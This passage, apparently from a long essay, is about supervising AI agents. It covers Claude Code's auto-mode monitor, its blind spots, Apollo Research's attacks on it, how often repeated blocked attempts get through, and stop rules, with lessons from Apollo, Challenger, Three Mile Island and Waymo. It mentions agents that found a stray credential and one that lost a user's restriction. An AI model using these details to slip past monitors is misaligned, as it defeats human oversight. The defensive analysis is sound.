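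Asking about uncertain cases didn't help more because the model was usually confident, even when wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below Yan's confidence threshold. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five also received different action labels in different runs, while ten clear tools received the same labels every time. In normal use, the proxy saves a tool's label and reuses it, which prevents the tool from being forbidden one day and allowed the next but also preserves any mistake.

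Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable enough to be a security boundary on their own. The test covered only ordinary tool descriptions, and deliberately misleading ones would probably produce more errors. A team with a few dozen tools could have someone check the saved labels once, which would probably take less time than answering prompts about them.

### Review by another AI model

Auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a monitor replaces most permission prompts, combines ordinary rules with a model's judgment. In its current documentation on permission modes, Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks, with a few exceptions:

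1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A matching prohibition blocks the action, a matching "ask" rule produces a prompt, and a sufficiently narrow "allow" rule lets the action run.
2. If no rule decides the matter, actions that only read information and edits inside the project run without review. Edits to protected files, which include Claude Code's own settings, do not.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the monitor.
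4. If the monitor blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

The monitor therefore reviews shell commands, network access and similar actions, where a mistake could do more damage. A few actions, such as deleting the user's whole home directory, never get automatic approval.

The monitor receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the monitor into approving something, and the contents so that hostile text in a file couldn't influence it. The monitor also did worse on a test of overreach when Anthropic included this material. But without it, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's ID or made it up.

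The monitor can read a request such as "wait until I review before deploying" and work out which later actions the request forbids, which a software check could not do. It continues to block those actions even if the agent decides the condition has been met. But the monitor rereads the conversation at each check instead of storing the request as a rule, so it can lose the restriction if compaction removes the message, much as Yue's agent lost hers. When the user needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action.

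The monitor tends to interpret a user's consent too broadly, so the current documentation sets a fairly strict standard for consent. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the project branch whose history the agent would overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user grants it as standing permission. Even specific consent doesn't clear a hard deny, such as the one on sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic also lets organizations add their own hard denies.

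Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, although it still asks when the user's prompt explicitly relies on such questions. Users are interrupted less, but they are also less likely to get the chance to clarify an ambiguous instruction.

Unlike a written software rule, a model can change in unexpected ways when its developer tries to improve it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to find the monitor's weaknesses. Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, so the change was worthwhile. But because an improvement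 can also introduce new misses, a developer should rerun old tests after each one.

### Counting repeated blocks

Claude Code switches from auto mode to manual approval after three consecutive blocked actions or twenty in a session. A counter enforces this rule, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the monitor detecting that something is wrong. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

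The limit on consecutive blocks matters because an agent that keeps trying gets more chances to succeed. Suppose the monitor catches 89 percent of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's study, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is

1 − 0.89<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.30

and for twenty attempts it is about 0.90. Real attempts aren't independent, since a monitor that recognizes a danger once will probably recognize it again. Still, a per-command catch rate can make the monitor look safer than it is against a persistent agent.

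False alarms would rarely trigger the limit of three if they were independent. At a rate of 0.4 percent, the chance that any particular three actions would all be false alarms is about 1 in 16 million. In practice, false alarms cluster, and Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks information about the user's systems. At the same rate, false alarms alone would reach the limit of twenty after about 5,000 actions on average, so a very long session might return to manual approval even if nothing had gone wrong.

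When an agent runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask. In its March article, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run at the threshold. According to the current documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the blocked action and lets the agent keep working. This avoids losing hours of work to a few false alarms, but the count no longer stops an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions. A team that leaves agents running overnight should therefore set its own limit and have software end the run there.

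### When nobody answers the page

OpenAI's 30-minute rule still needs a default action for when nobody responds. In its technical report on the 2026 incident, OpenAI says it is building infrastructure to terminate an evaluation automatically if paged staff don't respond within "a short period of time," but it doesn't specify how long that is.

OpenAI is also building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. The credential drill showed that an automatic stop needs company-wide tools like these.

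The planned termination protects more against engineers failing to respond than against their taking too long to decide. OpenAI doesn't explain what counts as a response. If acknowledging the page is enough, an engineer could stop the timer within a minute and then spend half an hour investigating whether the activity is safe while the agent keeps running. A stricter version would stop the timer only when someone paused the activity or recorded why it could continue.

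Terminating by default suits evaluations because the company can usually run them again. If there were ten false alerts a week and staff failed to answer one in twenty, the company would lose one evaluation every two weeks, which seems acceptable. Terminating an agent halfway through moving a customer database would be riskier, so the default there might be to finish the current step, save the state and then pause.

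Yan suggests the opposite default for actions that people can undo. The user would see a short countdown, and the action would go ahead unless they canceled it. This makes sense for moving an email to a folder, where a mistake takes a few seconds to reverse, but it would be a poor default for sending the email.

### Rockets that end their own flights

A rocket that veers off course after launch can threaten people on the ground within seconds. So for decades, range safety officers tracked each rocket's position and sent a radio command to end the flight if it crossed a preset limit. Specialists drew these limits before launch so that debris would fall away from populated areas. The officer judged whether the tracking data were valid and carried out the rule.

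Onboard computers increasingly carry out flight safety rules. An autonomous flight safety system takes the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and motion sensors, compares them with limits loaded before launch and triggers the termination system if the rocket violates one. The range at Cape Canaveral first relied on such a system in February 2017, for a SpaceX Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the International Space Station. The system removes the delay of sending data to the ground and waiting for an officer to act, but people still have to decide the rules before launch.

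Relying on ground equipment can end a flight unnecessarily. In May 2017, about four minutes into the first launch of Rocket Lab's Electron, safety officials stopped receiving usable position data and ended the flight, as their procedures required. Rocket Lab's investigation found that a contractor had misconfigured ground equipment and that the rocket was flying normally. An onboard system would not have needed the data link to the ground, but onboard systems depend on their own sensors, and bad readings can also cause an unnecessary stop. This nearly happened in 1985, when controllers overrode an automatic cutoff on a Space Shuttle engine.

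Automatic termination can also come too late. During the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the rocket lost altitude and began to tumble. According to SpaceX, the onboard system issued the destruct command and the explosives fired as expected, but the rocket took longer than expected to break up. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American commercial launches, closed its investigation with 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX improved and requalified the system before the next flight that November, when the system detected a rule violation and ended the upper stage's flight.

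The decision to stop is in some ways easier to automate for rockets than for AI agents, because a rocket's position and speed can be measured and engineers can calculate where the debris would land. Monitoring an AI agent often requires interpreting what an action means and judging whether the user wanted it. Fully automatic stops are therefore easiest to justify for triggers that need little interpretation, such as an agent exceeding its budget or using a credential issued to someone else.

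The Starship delay occurred while the action was being carried out, after the software had triggered it. A command to stop an agent can fail in a similar way if it ends the main process but leaves behind scheduled jobs, copies of the agent or working credentials. A team can check for this by starting a harmless agent that launches several background tasks, triggering the stop, and timing how long all of the agent's activity takes to end.

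## Go/no-go polls and the supervisor's time

Most of the rules described so far take effect when something goes wrong. At a commit point, someone has to decide whether to continue even if everything is working. Flight controllers make that decision with a go/no-go poll. A poll takes seconds, but everyone with relevant knowledge has to be available for it.

### How a poll works

In Apollo's Mission Control, the Flight Director called on the consoles one after another, and each controller answered "go" or "no-go" for one part of the mission. Kraft's *This Is Mission Control* lists the positions, including the flight dynamics officer, who monitored the trajectory, and the flight surgeon, who monitored the crew's condition. The controllers responsible for the spacecraft had a support room where, according to Kranz and Covington, each spacecraft system had its own specialist. A controller's one-word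 answer could therefore sum up the work of several people.

The controllers based their answers on written criteria. Charts listed what the spacecraft had to be able to do before each phase of the flight could begin or continue. Keyser defines a "go" as "a statement of confidence" that the vehicle and crew can complete the next phase or return safely from it. This is a stronger claim than having no objection, because a controller whose screen had frozen would know of no fault but couldn't honestly say "go."

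After the last controller answered, the Flight Director made the decision rather than going by the majority, because nine controllers who said "go" would know little about the system that worried the tenth.

### The commit points of an Apollo landing

According to Keyser, a crew that received a no-go did not enter the next phase, and instead flew an alternate mission or ended the flight. The consequences of a no-go varied with the stage of the trip to the lunar surface.

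| Commit point | After a no-go |
|---|---|
| Translunar injection, the engine burn that leaves Earth orbit | Fly an alternate mission in Earth orbit, or come home |
| Lunar orbit insertion | Swing around the Moon and return to Earth |
| Undocking the lunar module | Stay docked |
| Descent orbit insertion, the burn that lowers the lunar module's orbit | Return to the command module |
| Starting the powered descent | Return to the command module |
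| Continuing the powered descent, first five minutes | Abort to orbit |
| Continuing the powered descent, after five minutes | Land if possible, and take off about two hours later |
| Staying on the Moon | Lift off at the next opportunity |

Until the powered descent began, the crew could usually wait in a stable orbit while people on the ground investigated a problem. A no-go a few minutes into the descent would have ended the landing. On Apollo 16, NASA used the chance to wait when the backup steering for the command module's main engine began to oscillate. The lunar module had already separated, and the astronauts needed that engine to get home. The two spacecraft moved back together, and the manager of the spacecraft program told Kraft that the mission would probably have to end. By the time the managers met again, controllers and engineers had shown through tests and simulations that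 the oscillations would have died out, and the crew went on to land.

NASA still polls before translunar injection (TLI). NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) records that on April 2, 2026, the mission management team polled "go" for the burn of five minutes and 49 seconds that sent four astronauts toward the Moon. Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2* calls this the most critical decision after launch, because once the engine fires the crew is committed to a nine-day trip. The managers had reviewed the spacecraft's performance in Earth orbit, and the lead flight director then told the controllers and crew that they were "go for TLI," CBS News (2026) reported. The decision therefore had two levels, with managers clearing the burn and the flight director keeping authority over the control room.

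### What a poll adds to a written rule

A poll can bring out a worry that no rule covers. It also identifies who gave each answer, so a controller can't assume that someone else has checked the batteries.

Calling on people by name also exposes silence. Suppose a decision depends on ten people, and each has a 5 percent chance of having dropped off the line. The chance that at least one is missing is

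1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40

If the person in charge asks whether anyone objects and hears nothing, there is a 40 percent chance that someone never heard the question. A roll call makes it obvious when someone's answer is missing.

Larger polls, however, are more likely to produce a needless no-go. If each of ten people wrongly answers "no-go" 2 percent of the time, about 18 percent of polls will have at least one. It makes sense to include only people who know something the others don't.

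A poll also depends on honest answers. In The Space Review's *Witnesses*, flight controller Jerry Bostick recalled a Gemini simulation in which he read the wrong line and called for an abort. He admitted the mistake and kept his place, while two other candidates who made excuses for their mistakes went home. Bostick remembered no bluffing during real missions, because the simulations had weeded out the bluffers. Kranz, who reviewed the article, objected that such stories had become "common lore." To his knowledge, Kraft had removed controllers over their performance in simulations only twice.

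Memories like these are weak evidence for polls. They come from people who were proud of how they worked, and they show what the controllers valued but not how many bad decisions the polls prevented. The records of a poll that failed are much more detailed.

### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close the gap. NASA had launch criteria, readiness reviews and polls, but the officials who approved the launch never learned that, the night before, engineers who worked on the joint had argued against launching.

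NASA already had a rule about the seals, but it no longer stopped launches. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, traced this back to June 1985, when engineers opened a booster joint from an earlier flight. They found that its primary O-ring had never sealed and that gas had eroded the backup ring as well. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and a Marshall committee responded with a launch constraint, which by Marshall's definition stood until someone resolved the problem or gave good reason to think it wouldn't occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six consecutive flights and then for Challenger's.

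Mulloy told the Commission that a launch constraint meant presenting the latest data at the next readiness review. On that reading, it never stopped anyone from flying. NASA's procedures required Marshall to tell the shuttle program's manager about launch constraints, but neither he nor the official above him knew about this one. Marshall had also recorded it against the joint at the booster's nozzle, whereas the joint that failed on Challenger was a "field joint" between two segments of the booster. One Marshall document described the constraint as covering all O-ring problems, but the report that tracked erosion in the field joints did not list it.

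On January 27, managers called off that day's launch because of crosswinds. At about 1 p.m. they polled the relevant staff on trying again the next morning, and nobody raised a concern about the boosters. About an hour and a half later, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, met to discuss the forecast of a night well below freezing. The managers had asked people to call if problems came up, so after the poll they took the absence of a call to mean "go."

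That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida took part in a teleconference. As the Presidential Commission recounts, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. More soot had leaked past a primary seal on that flight than on any other. In a 1985 bench test by the company, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal that moved away from it. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

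NASA's managers reasonably replied that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify the danger when asked.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the company's objection. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to put on his "management hat," and four managers decided the company's position. Lund later testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and that before that evening Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready.

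Thiokol couldn't prove that the joint would hold in such cold, and because every earlier flight with damaged seals had come back, it couldn't prove that the joint would fail. On that evidence, whichever side had to prove its case would lose the argument. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier flights, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. But the Commission concluded that the company had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

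At about 11 p.m., Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he "was never asked nor polled," and by then he regarded the decision as management's to make. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had pressed for a delay during the break and again as soon as the call ended. But the record shows no objection from either man when Reinartz asked.

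The objections went no higher. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about half an hour later to discuss the booster recovery ships, but didn't mention the O-rings. He considered the matter closed at his own level because no launch criterion covered the temperature of the joint. The management team met at 9 the next morning, and the Commission found no sign that anyone there discussed the seals. An inspection crew had measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster, not far from the joint that failed, but didn't report it because there was no criterion for surface temperature.

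The team did discuss ice on the launch pad. Aldrich polled representatives of Rockwell, which built the orbiter, and one of them recalled saying that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly." NASA's managers took this as a reservation, and the Commission also found the answer ambiguous. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, said "'maybe' isn't an answer." The Commission thought NASA should have told the crew about the ice, although it did not cause the accident. Forty years later, all four Artemis II astronauts took part in their flight readiness review, according to KWBU (2026).

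A better poll might not have saved Challenger. If Aldrich had polled Thiokol as a single position, Kilminster would presumably have said "go," as he had already done in writing. The poll would have had to include the engineers who worked on the seals, with Aldrich listening. A written temperature limit seems more likely to have worked, and the launch director testified that he would not have violated one. But he said so after the accident, and Mulloy's waivers show that a written limit can fail too.

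### Commit points for agents

Supervisors of AI agents can hold go/no-go polls at the few moments when an agent is about to gain the ability to do much more damage. The proposed scheme below, which nobody has tested, adapts Apollo's method to four of these moments.

| Commit point | Who answers, and what "go" means | If someone doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a long or unattended run | The person who set the task: its limits are in writing. The engineer responsible for the sandbox: the limits and logs worked when tested today. The on-call responder: I can respond within the deadline | The run doesn't start |
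| Granting a credential or network access | The system's owner: the task needs this access, and less would not be enough. A security engineer: the access will expire, and we can cancel it at once | The agent keeps only the access it has |
| Deploying the agent's work | A reviewer who didn't run the agent: I have read and tested the change. The live system's owner: we have practiced undoing it | The old version stays in service |
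| Restarting after a stop | The investigator: we know the cause and have fixed it. The owner of any affected system: we have checked for damage and repaired it. A security engineer: no copies, scheduled jobs or stolen credentials remain | The agent stays off |

One named person then decides, preferably someone whose deadlines don't depend on the answer. In a small team, one person may have to answer several of the questions. A developer working alone can only use the table as a checklist, which may still be useful but doesn't draw on anyone else's knowledge.

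The Challenger decision suggests how to run a go/no-go poll. The person in charge should call on people by name instead of asking for objections, and treat anything other than "go" as a no-go. The engineer who did the checking should answer directly, and if a manager disagrees, the person in charge should hear both. Answers should lapse when the facts change, unlike the "go" that managers collected before Thiokol's engineers had studied the forecast.

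Suppose the company in the credential drill wants to restart agent 12. The head of security polls three people. The investigator says "go," because the password the agent found no longer works. The database's owner also says "go," after checking that no records changed. The security engineer says, "I think that was the only password lying around." The head of security treats this as a no-go. The engineer searches the other configuration files, finds a second working password and cancels it. The company loses half an hour of one agent's work because of the delay.

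The poll should come before the first step that the agent can't safely leave unfinished, while treating silence as a no-go still costs little.

Software can answer a poll about facts it can test, such as whether a sample log entry arrived. But a program that reports "go" whenever it has received no alerts has the same problem as the controller with the frozen screen, because it would also report "go" if alerts had stopped reaching it. Polls should also be rare, since people who said "go" many times a day would probably develop the same approval fatigue as people who answer permission prompts.

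### How many responders a team needs

A poll before a run can establish that a responder is on call, but not that the responder will have time. Whether one person can meet a 30-minute deadline depends on how many other alerts are waiting. If λ alerts arrive per hour and each takes m minutes to investigate, the work needs

a = λm / 60

people on average. Six alerts an hour at 15 minutes each need 1.5 people, so one responder would fall further and further behind.

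Two responders could keep up on average, but alerts don't arrive evenly. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the consequences for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. If alerts arrive independently and the time each one takes varies randomly around the average, the probability that all c responders are busy when an alert comes in is

C = A / (A + 1 + a + a<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + a<sup>c−1</sup>/(c−1)!), where A = (a<sup>c</sup>/c!) · c/(c − a)

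The average wait is Cm/(c − a) minutes, and the probability of waiting longer than t minutes is

C · e<sup>−(c − a)t/m</sup>

The half-hour deadline includes both waiting and investigation. The table assumes each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate, so an alert can wait at most 15 minutes before work on it starts.

| Alerts per hour | Responders on duty | Average wait | Wait over 15 minutes | Wait over 30 minutes |
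|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 19 minutes | 39% | 24% |
| 6 | 3 | 2.4 minutes | 5% | 1% |
| 12 | 3 | Keeps growing | | |
| 12 | 4 | 7.6 minutes | 19% | 7% |

With two responders, nearly a quarter of alerts would pass the deadline before anyone opened them, although each responder would be idle a quarter of the time. That idle time keeps the queue short, but a manager trying to save money might see it as waste. A third responder cuts the average wait by about seven-eighths. But keeping three people on duty around the clock takes 504 hours of work a week, which requires 13 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness.

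The formula is too optimistic for a serious incident, because it treats alerts as unrelated. In the credential drill, three agents set off alerts within about five minutes because they had all found the same password. When alerts arrive faster than people can handle them, an alert that comes in T minutes after the surge began waits roughly

(a/c − 1)T

minutes. If alerts jump to 24 an hour and three people are on duty, a/c is 2. An alert that arrives half an hour into the surge then waits half an hour. A fourth responder only postpones that point until an hour into the surge.

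### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

A surge like this happened on December 20, 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

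Waymo (2026) described the result in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stayed at dark intersections while they waited for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

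Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars driving in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary traffic, rather than the queue, caused some of these stops. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled cars, but it probably mistook stops for cars. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services.

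Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. It says the checks had worked in smaller outages, but Waymo was now refining them to match the size of its fleet. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so requests at even a modest share of them could add up to a lot of work.

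It is unclear how much work this takes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles as of that February. But according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), neither Waymo nor the six other companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed how often their cars need help. As a rough illustration, if all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment, with 70 assistants free and each answer taking a minute, each assistant would have had about 12 requests and the last cars would have waited about 11 minutes. The real requests came over several hours, but many cars must have sent more than one.

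Waymo's main remedy was to decide more in advance. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Waymo didn't report in either of its accounts of the outage how often an assistant told a car not to proceed, so outsiders can't judge how much protection those checks provided.

The other problem was where the cars waited, since a car that pauses in an intersection may block an ambulance. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the industry's definitions should set a minimum standard for the safe condition an automated vehicle reaches when it can't continue. An agent that pauses before sending an email gets in nobody's way, but software agents sometimes need a similar standard. One that pauses while holding a lock on a shared database can stop everyone else's work,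 so by default it should release the lock before it waits.

Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. A team supervising agents can set a trigger on its own queue in the same way. When every responder is busy and B alerts are already waiting, the next one will wait an average of

(B + 1)m / c

minutes. With three responders and 15 minutes per alert, the expected wait reaches 15 minutes when two alerts are waiting. At that point, software could stop new runs from starting and pause every agent that has an unread alert, without waiting for someone to notice the backlog.

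## Following a rule, departing from it, and acting without one

When a rule pauses an agent, the person supervising it may be convinced that the rule is wrong in that case, and has to choose whether to follow it. Astronauts, flight controllers and nuclear plant operators have faced the same choice with far more at stake. Some followed the rule, some set it aside, and at least one had no rule to follow.

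### A rule that worked without a diagnosis

On March 16, 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked their Gemini 8 spacecraft with an Agena, an uncrewed target vehicle. According to NASA, just before they passed out of radio range, Mission Control told them what to do if the Agena's attitude control system "goes wild." Soon afterward, the joined vehicles began to turn.

The crew switched off the Agena's control system, which made the rotation worse. According to NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report Gemini VIII*, the Agena had been counteracting the rotation. The fault was in a thruster on the crew's own spacecraft that had come on without a command. The crew undocked about 15 minutes after the trouble began, and without the Agena's mass the spacecraft spun much faster. About two minutes later, they turned off the main thrusters and regained control with a separate set meant for reentry.

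Those thrusters belonged to the reentry system, which had two independent rings of them. Data received in Hawaii showed that the crew had activated both rings and that less than half the propellant remained in each. The mission rules required controllers to end the flight under those conditions. During the same pass over Hawaii, the Flight Director announced that the crew would land in the western Pacific two orbits later.

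The Flight Director chose the landing zone without needing to know why the spacecraft had spun. Recorded data already pointed to thruster 8, but the crew didn't report tracing the fault to it until the next orbit, after that decision.

Following the rule ended a three-day mission after less than 11 hours, with the spacewalk canceled and only two of ten experiments performed. The rule protected the propellant that would steer the capsule through the atmosphere. Before reentry, the crew reported that they had regained control of the main thrusters. Someone eager to continue could have argued that the problem was over, but repairing the thrusters did not replace any of that propellant, so the reason for the rule still held. Nobody can know whether a longer flight would have ended badly.

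### Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania followed their training and ruined the reactor. They had learned to keep the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, from filling completely with water. The tank normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it, which keeps the pressure steady. Without that cushion, small temperature changes can cause damaging swings in pressure.

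On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened and stuck. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. Coolant escaped, the pressure fell, and after about two minutes emergency pumps started automatically. The water level in the pressurizer rose because water was moving toward the open valve while steam formed elsewhere. The operators thought the pressurizer was about to overfill and sharply cut the emergency water.

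More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve and stopped the leak. By then the core was badly overheated, and about half of it eventually melted. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded in 1979 that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The rule against overfilling was based on the assumption that a full pressurizer meant plenty of water around the core. The falling pressure was evidence against that, but the operators hadn't been trained to see it that way. The plant's written procedure for a leak didn't help either, because it gave a falling water level as one of the signs.

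The accident is also an example of people overriding a correct rule. The automatic system followed a simple rule to add water when the pressure drops. The operators overrode it because another rule seemed more urgent.

The operators at Three Mile Island had little chance to learn from others' mistakes. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged the company to send plants clearer instructions, but Three Mile Island never received them.

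### Procedures keyed to symptoms

Emergency procedures at the time were mostly event-based. Operators identified the accident, such as a broken steam pipe or a coolant leak, and then followed the procedure for it. If they misidentified the accident, every later step could be wrong too.

After the accident, American regulators required plants to rewrite their procedures so that operators could respond before they had a diagnosis. Under a symptom-based procedure, operators check a few functions that the reactor always needs. They check whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether the core is covered and cool, and whether its heat has somewhere to go. They then restore whichever function is failing, whatever the cause.

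One of the most useful symptoms is the subcooling margin, which is how far the coolant is below its boiling point at the current pressure:

M = T<sub>boil</sub>(P) − T<sub>coolant</sub>

Water boils at about 646°F at 2,150 pounds per square inch, which is close to the normal pressure in such a reactor, but at about 577°F when the pressure falls to 1,300. Coolant at 580°F therefore has a margin of about 66 degrees at the higher pressure but boils at the lower one. Under a rule based on this margin, operators must keep the emergency water running while the margin is too small, however full the pressurizer looks. To follow the rule, they need a pressure gauge, a thermometer and a table of boiling points, but they don't have to know that a valve is stuck.

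Operators still have to find the leak eventually, so modern procedures also include diagnostic steps. A correct diagnosis can lead to a better response than a general rule would. Responding to symptoms also depends on accurate instruments. At Fukushima in 2011, the operators lost power to most of their gauges, and a gauge on the first reactor to melt down showed far more water than there was.

The rule "stop the agent if it is trying to steal data" is event-based, because someone must first work out what the agent is doing. The rule "stop the agent if it sends more than 100 megabytes to an address outside the company" is symptom-based. The second rule will stop some legitimate backups, but it will also stop a theft that nobody has recognized yet.

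### Two false readings

On December 12, 1965, Wally Schirra and Tom Stafford were on top of a Titan II rocket, ready to launch on Gemini 6A. The engines lit and, according to NASA, shut down after 1.2 seconds. The mission clock started anyway, which normally meant the rocket had left the ground. A rocket that loses its engines just above the pad falls back and burns, and the mission rules called for the crew to eject.

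Gemini had no escape tower to pull the whole capsule clear. The crew were to escape by ejection seat, from the pad until about 50 seconds after liftoff (Drew Ex Machina, 2015). Schirra had a second or two to decide whether to eject, and he did not pull the handle. He told Smithsonian Magazine that a light in the spacecraft and a call from the launch team both indicated liftoff, but that he "knew we had not lifted off."

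What he called a gut feeling had a physical basis. Schirra had flown on a Mercury rocket in 1962 and knew what liftoff felt like, whereas Stafford had never been to space. Explosive bolts also held the Titan to the pad until about four seconds after ignition. The engines had shut down after 1.2 seconds, so the rocket should still have been bolted down.

The clock had started because an electrical plug fell out of the rocket too early. According to Spaceflight Histories, the loose plug also triggered the shutdown, and a plastic dust cover left in one engine would probably have caused an abort anyway. Staying put was risky because leaking fuel had started a fire in the engine compartment, but ejecting might have been worse. Stafford said in a 1997 interview for NASA's oral history that he and Schirra had been soaking in pure oxygen, so the seats' rockets would have turned them into "two Roman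 candles." The same rocket launched them successfully three days later.

Schirra may not have broken the rule if it required a liftoff followed by engine failure, because there had been no liftoff. He rejected the measurement, much as Meehl's observer would ignore a formula that doesn't account for the broken leg.

A controller did something similar on July 29, 1985, during the launch of shuttle mission STS-51-F. Each main engine had two sensors measuring the temperature in a fuel pump, and software shut the engine down if they indicated dangerous overheating. About three and a half minutes into the flight, one of the center engine's sensors failed. The other failed about two minutes later, and the software shut the engine down even though it was healthy. The shuttle could still reach a lower orbit on the remaining two engines.

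About eight minutes after launch, one of the right engine's two sensors failed and the other's reading climbed toward the limit. Losing a second engine could have killed the crew. Jenny Howard, the engineer in Mission Control who monitored the engines, recommended that the crew disable the automatic shutdown. They did, the engine kept running, and the shuttle reached orbit.

The software was designed on the assumption that two sensors on one engine were unlikely to fail in the same way. By the time Howard decided, two had failed on the center engine and one on the right, which suggested a defect in the sensors. It could also have suggested a fault common to the engines, but an overheating pump should have affected her other readings, and those looked normal. If she had been wrong, the pump could have broken apart with nothing to shut it down.

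The crew had a switch to inhibit the limits, so NASA had anticipated that someone might need to use it. Howard's call overrode the software, but it may not have broken any written flight rule.

### Departures after a pause

The Apollo 16 controllers had hours, rather than seconds, to deal with the oscillating backup steering. The mission rules required a working backup before the lunar module could land, so the controllers first followed the rule and delayed the landing. They departed from it only after their analysis had cleared the backup.

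The delay lasted nearly six hours. While the crew waited in lunar orbit, they could still have used the lunar module's descent engine to send both spacecraft home, as Apollo 13's crew had, but they would lose that option once the lunar module landed. The primary steering worked throughout. NASA also limited the added risk by bringing the crew home a day early.

The docking of Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024 was riskier. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams were approaching the International Space Station on the capsule's first crewed flight when five thrusters failed. NASA's investigation report, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, found that the capsule could no longer move forward and could not dock unless some thrusters came back. According to NASA, the crew flew the capsule by hand at a holding point 200 meters from the station while controllers test-fired the thrusters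 and restored four. SpaceNews reported that the capsule docked more than an hour late.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote to the agency's staff in February 2026 that flight rules had been "appropriately challenged" during the approach (NASASpaceflight, 2026). He did not identify the rules, so readers cannot check how well their assumptions fitted the situation. The investigators approved of the decision to dock, explaining that backing away to try again, or returning to Earth at once, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew in greater danger.

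The crew and controllers were right to depart from the rule during the approach, but they should never have had to make up for a poor decision before launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first of those flights had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. The investigators found that NASA had accepted the risk without resolving the problem.

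### Apollo 12

Apollo 12 was 36.5 seconds into its launch on November 14, 1969, when lightning struck it. The strike disconnected all three of the spacecraft's fuel cells, leaving it on battery power. Kranz and Covington give the timings in seconds after liftoff:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 36.5 | Lightning strikes, warning lights come on, and the ground loses telemetry |
| 52 | The crew report losing the platform that tracks which way the spacecraft is pointing |
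| 60 | The ground regains the telemetry signal, but most of the electrical readings are missing |
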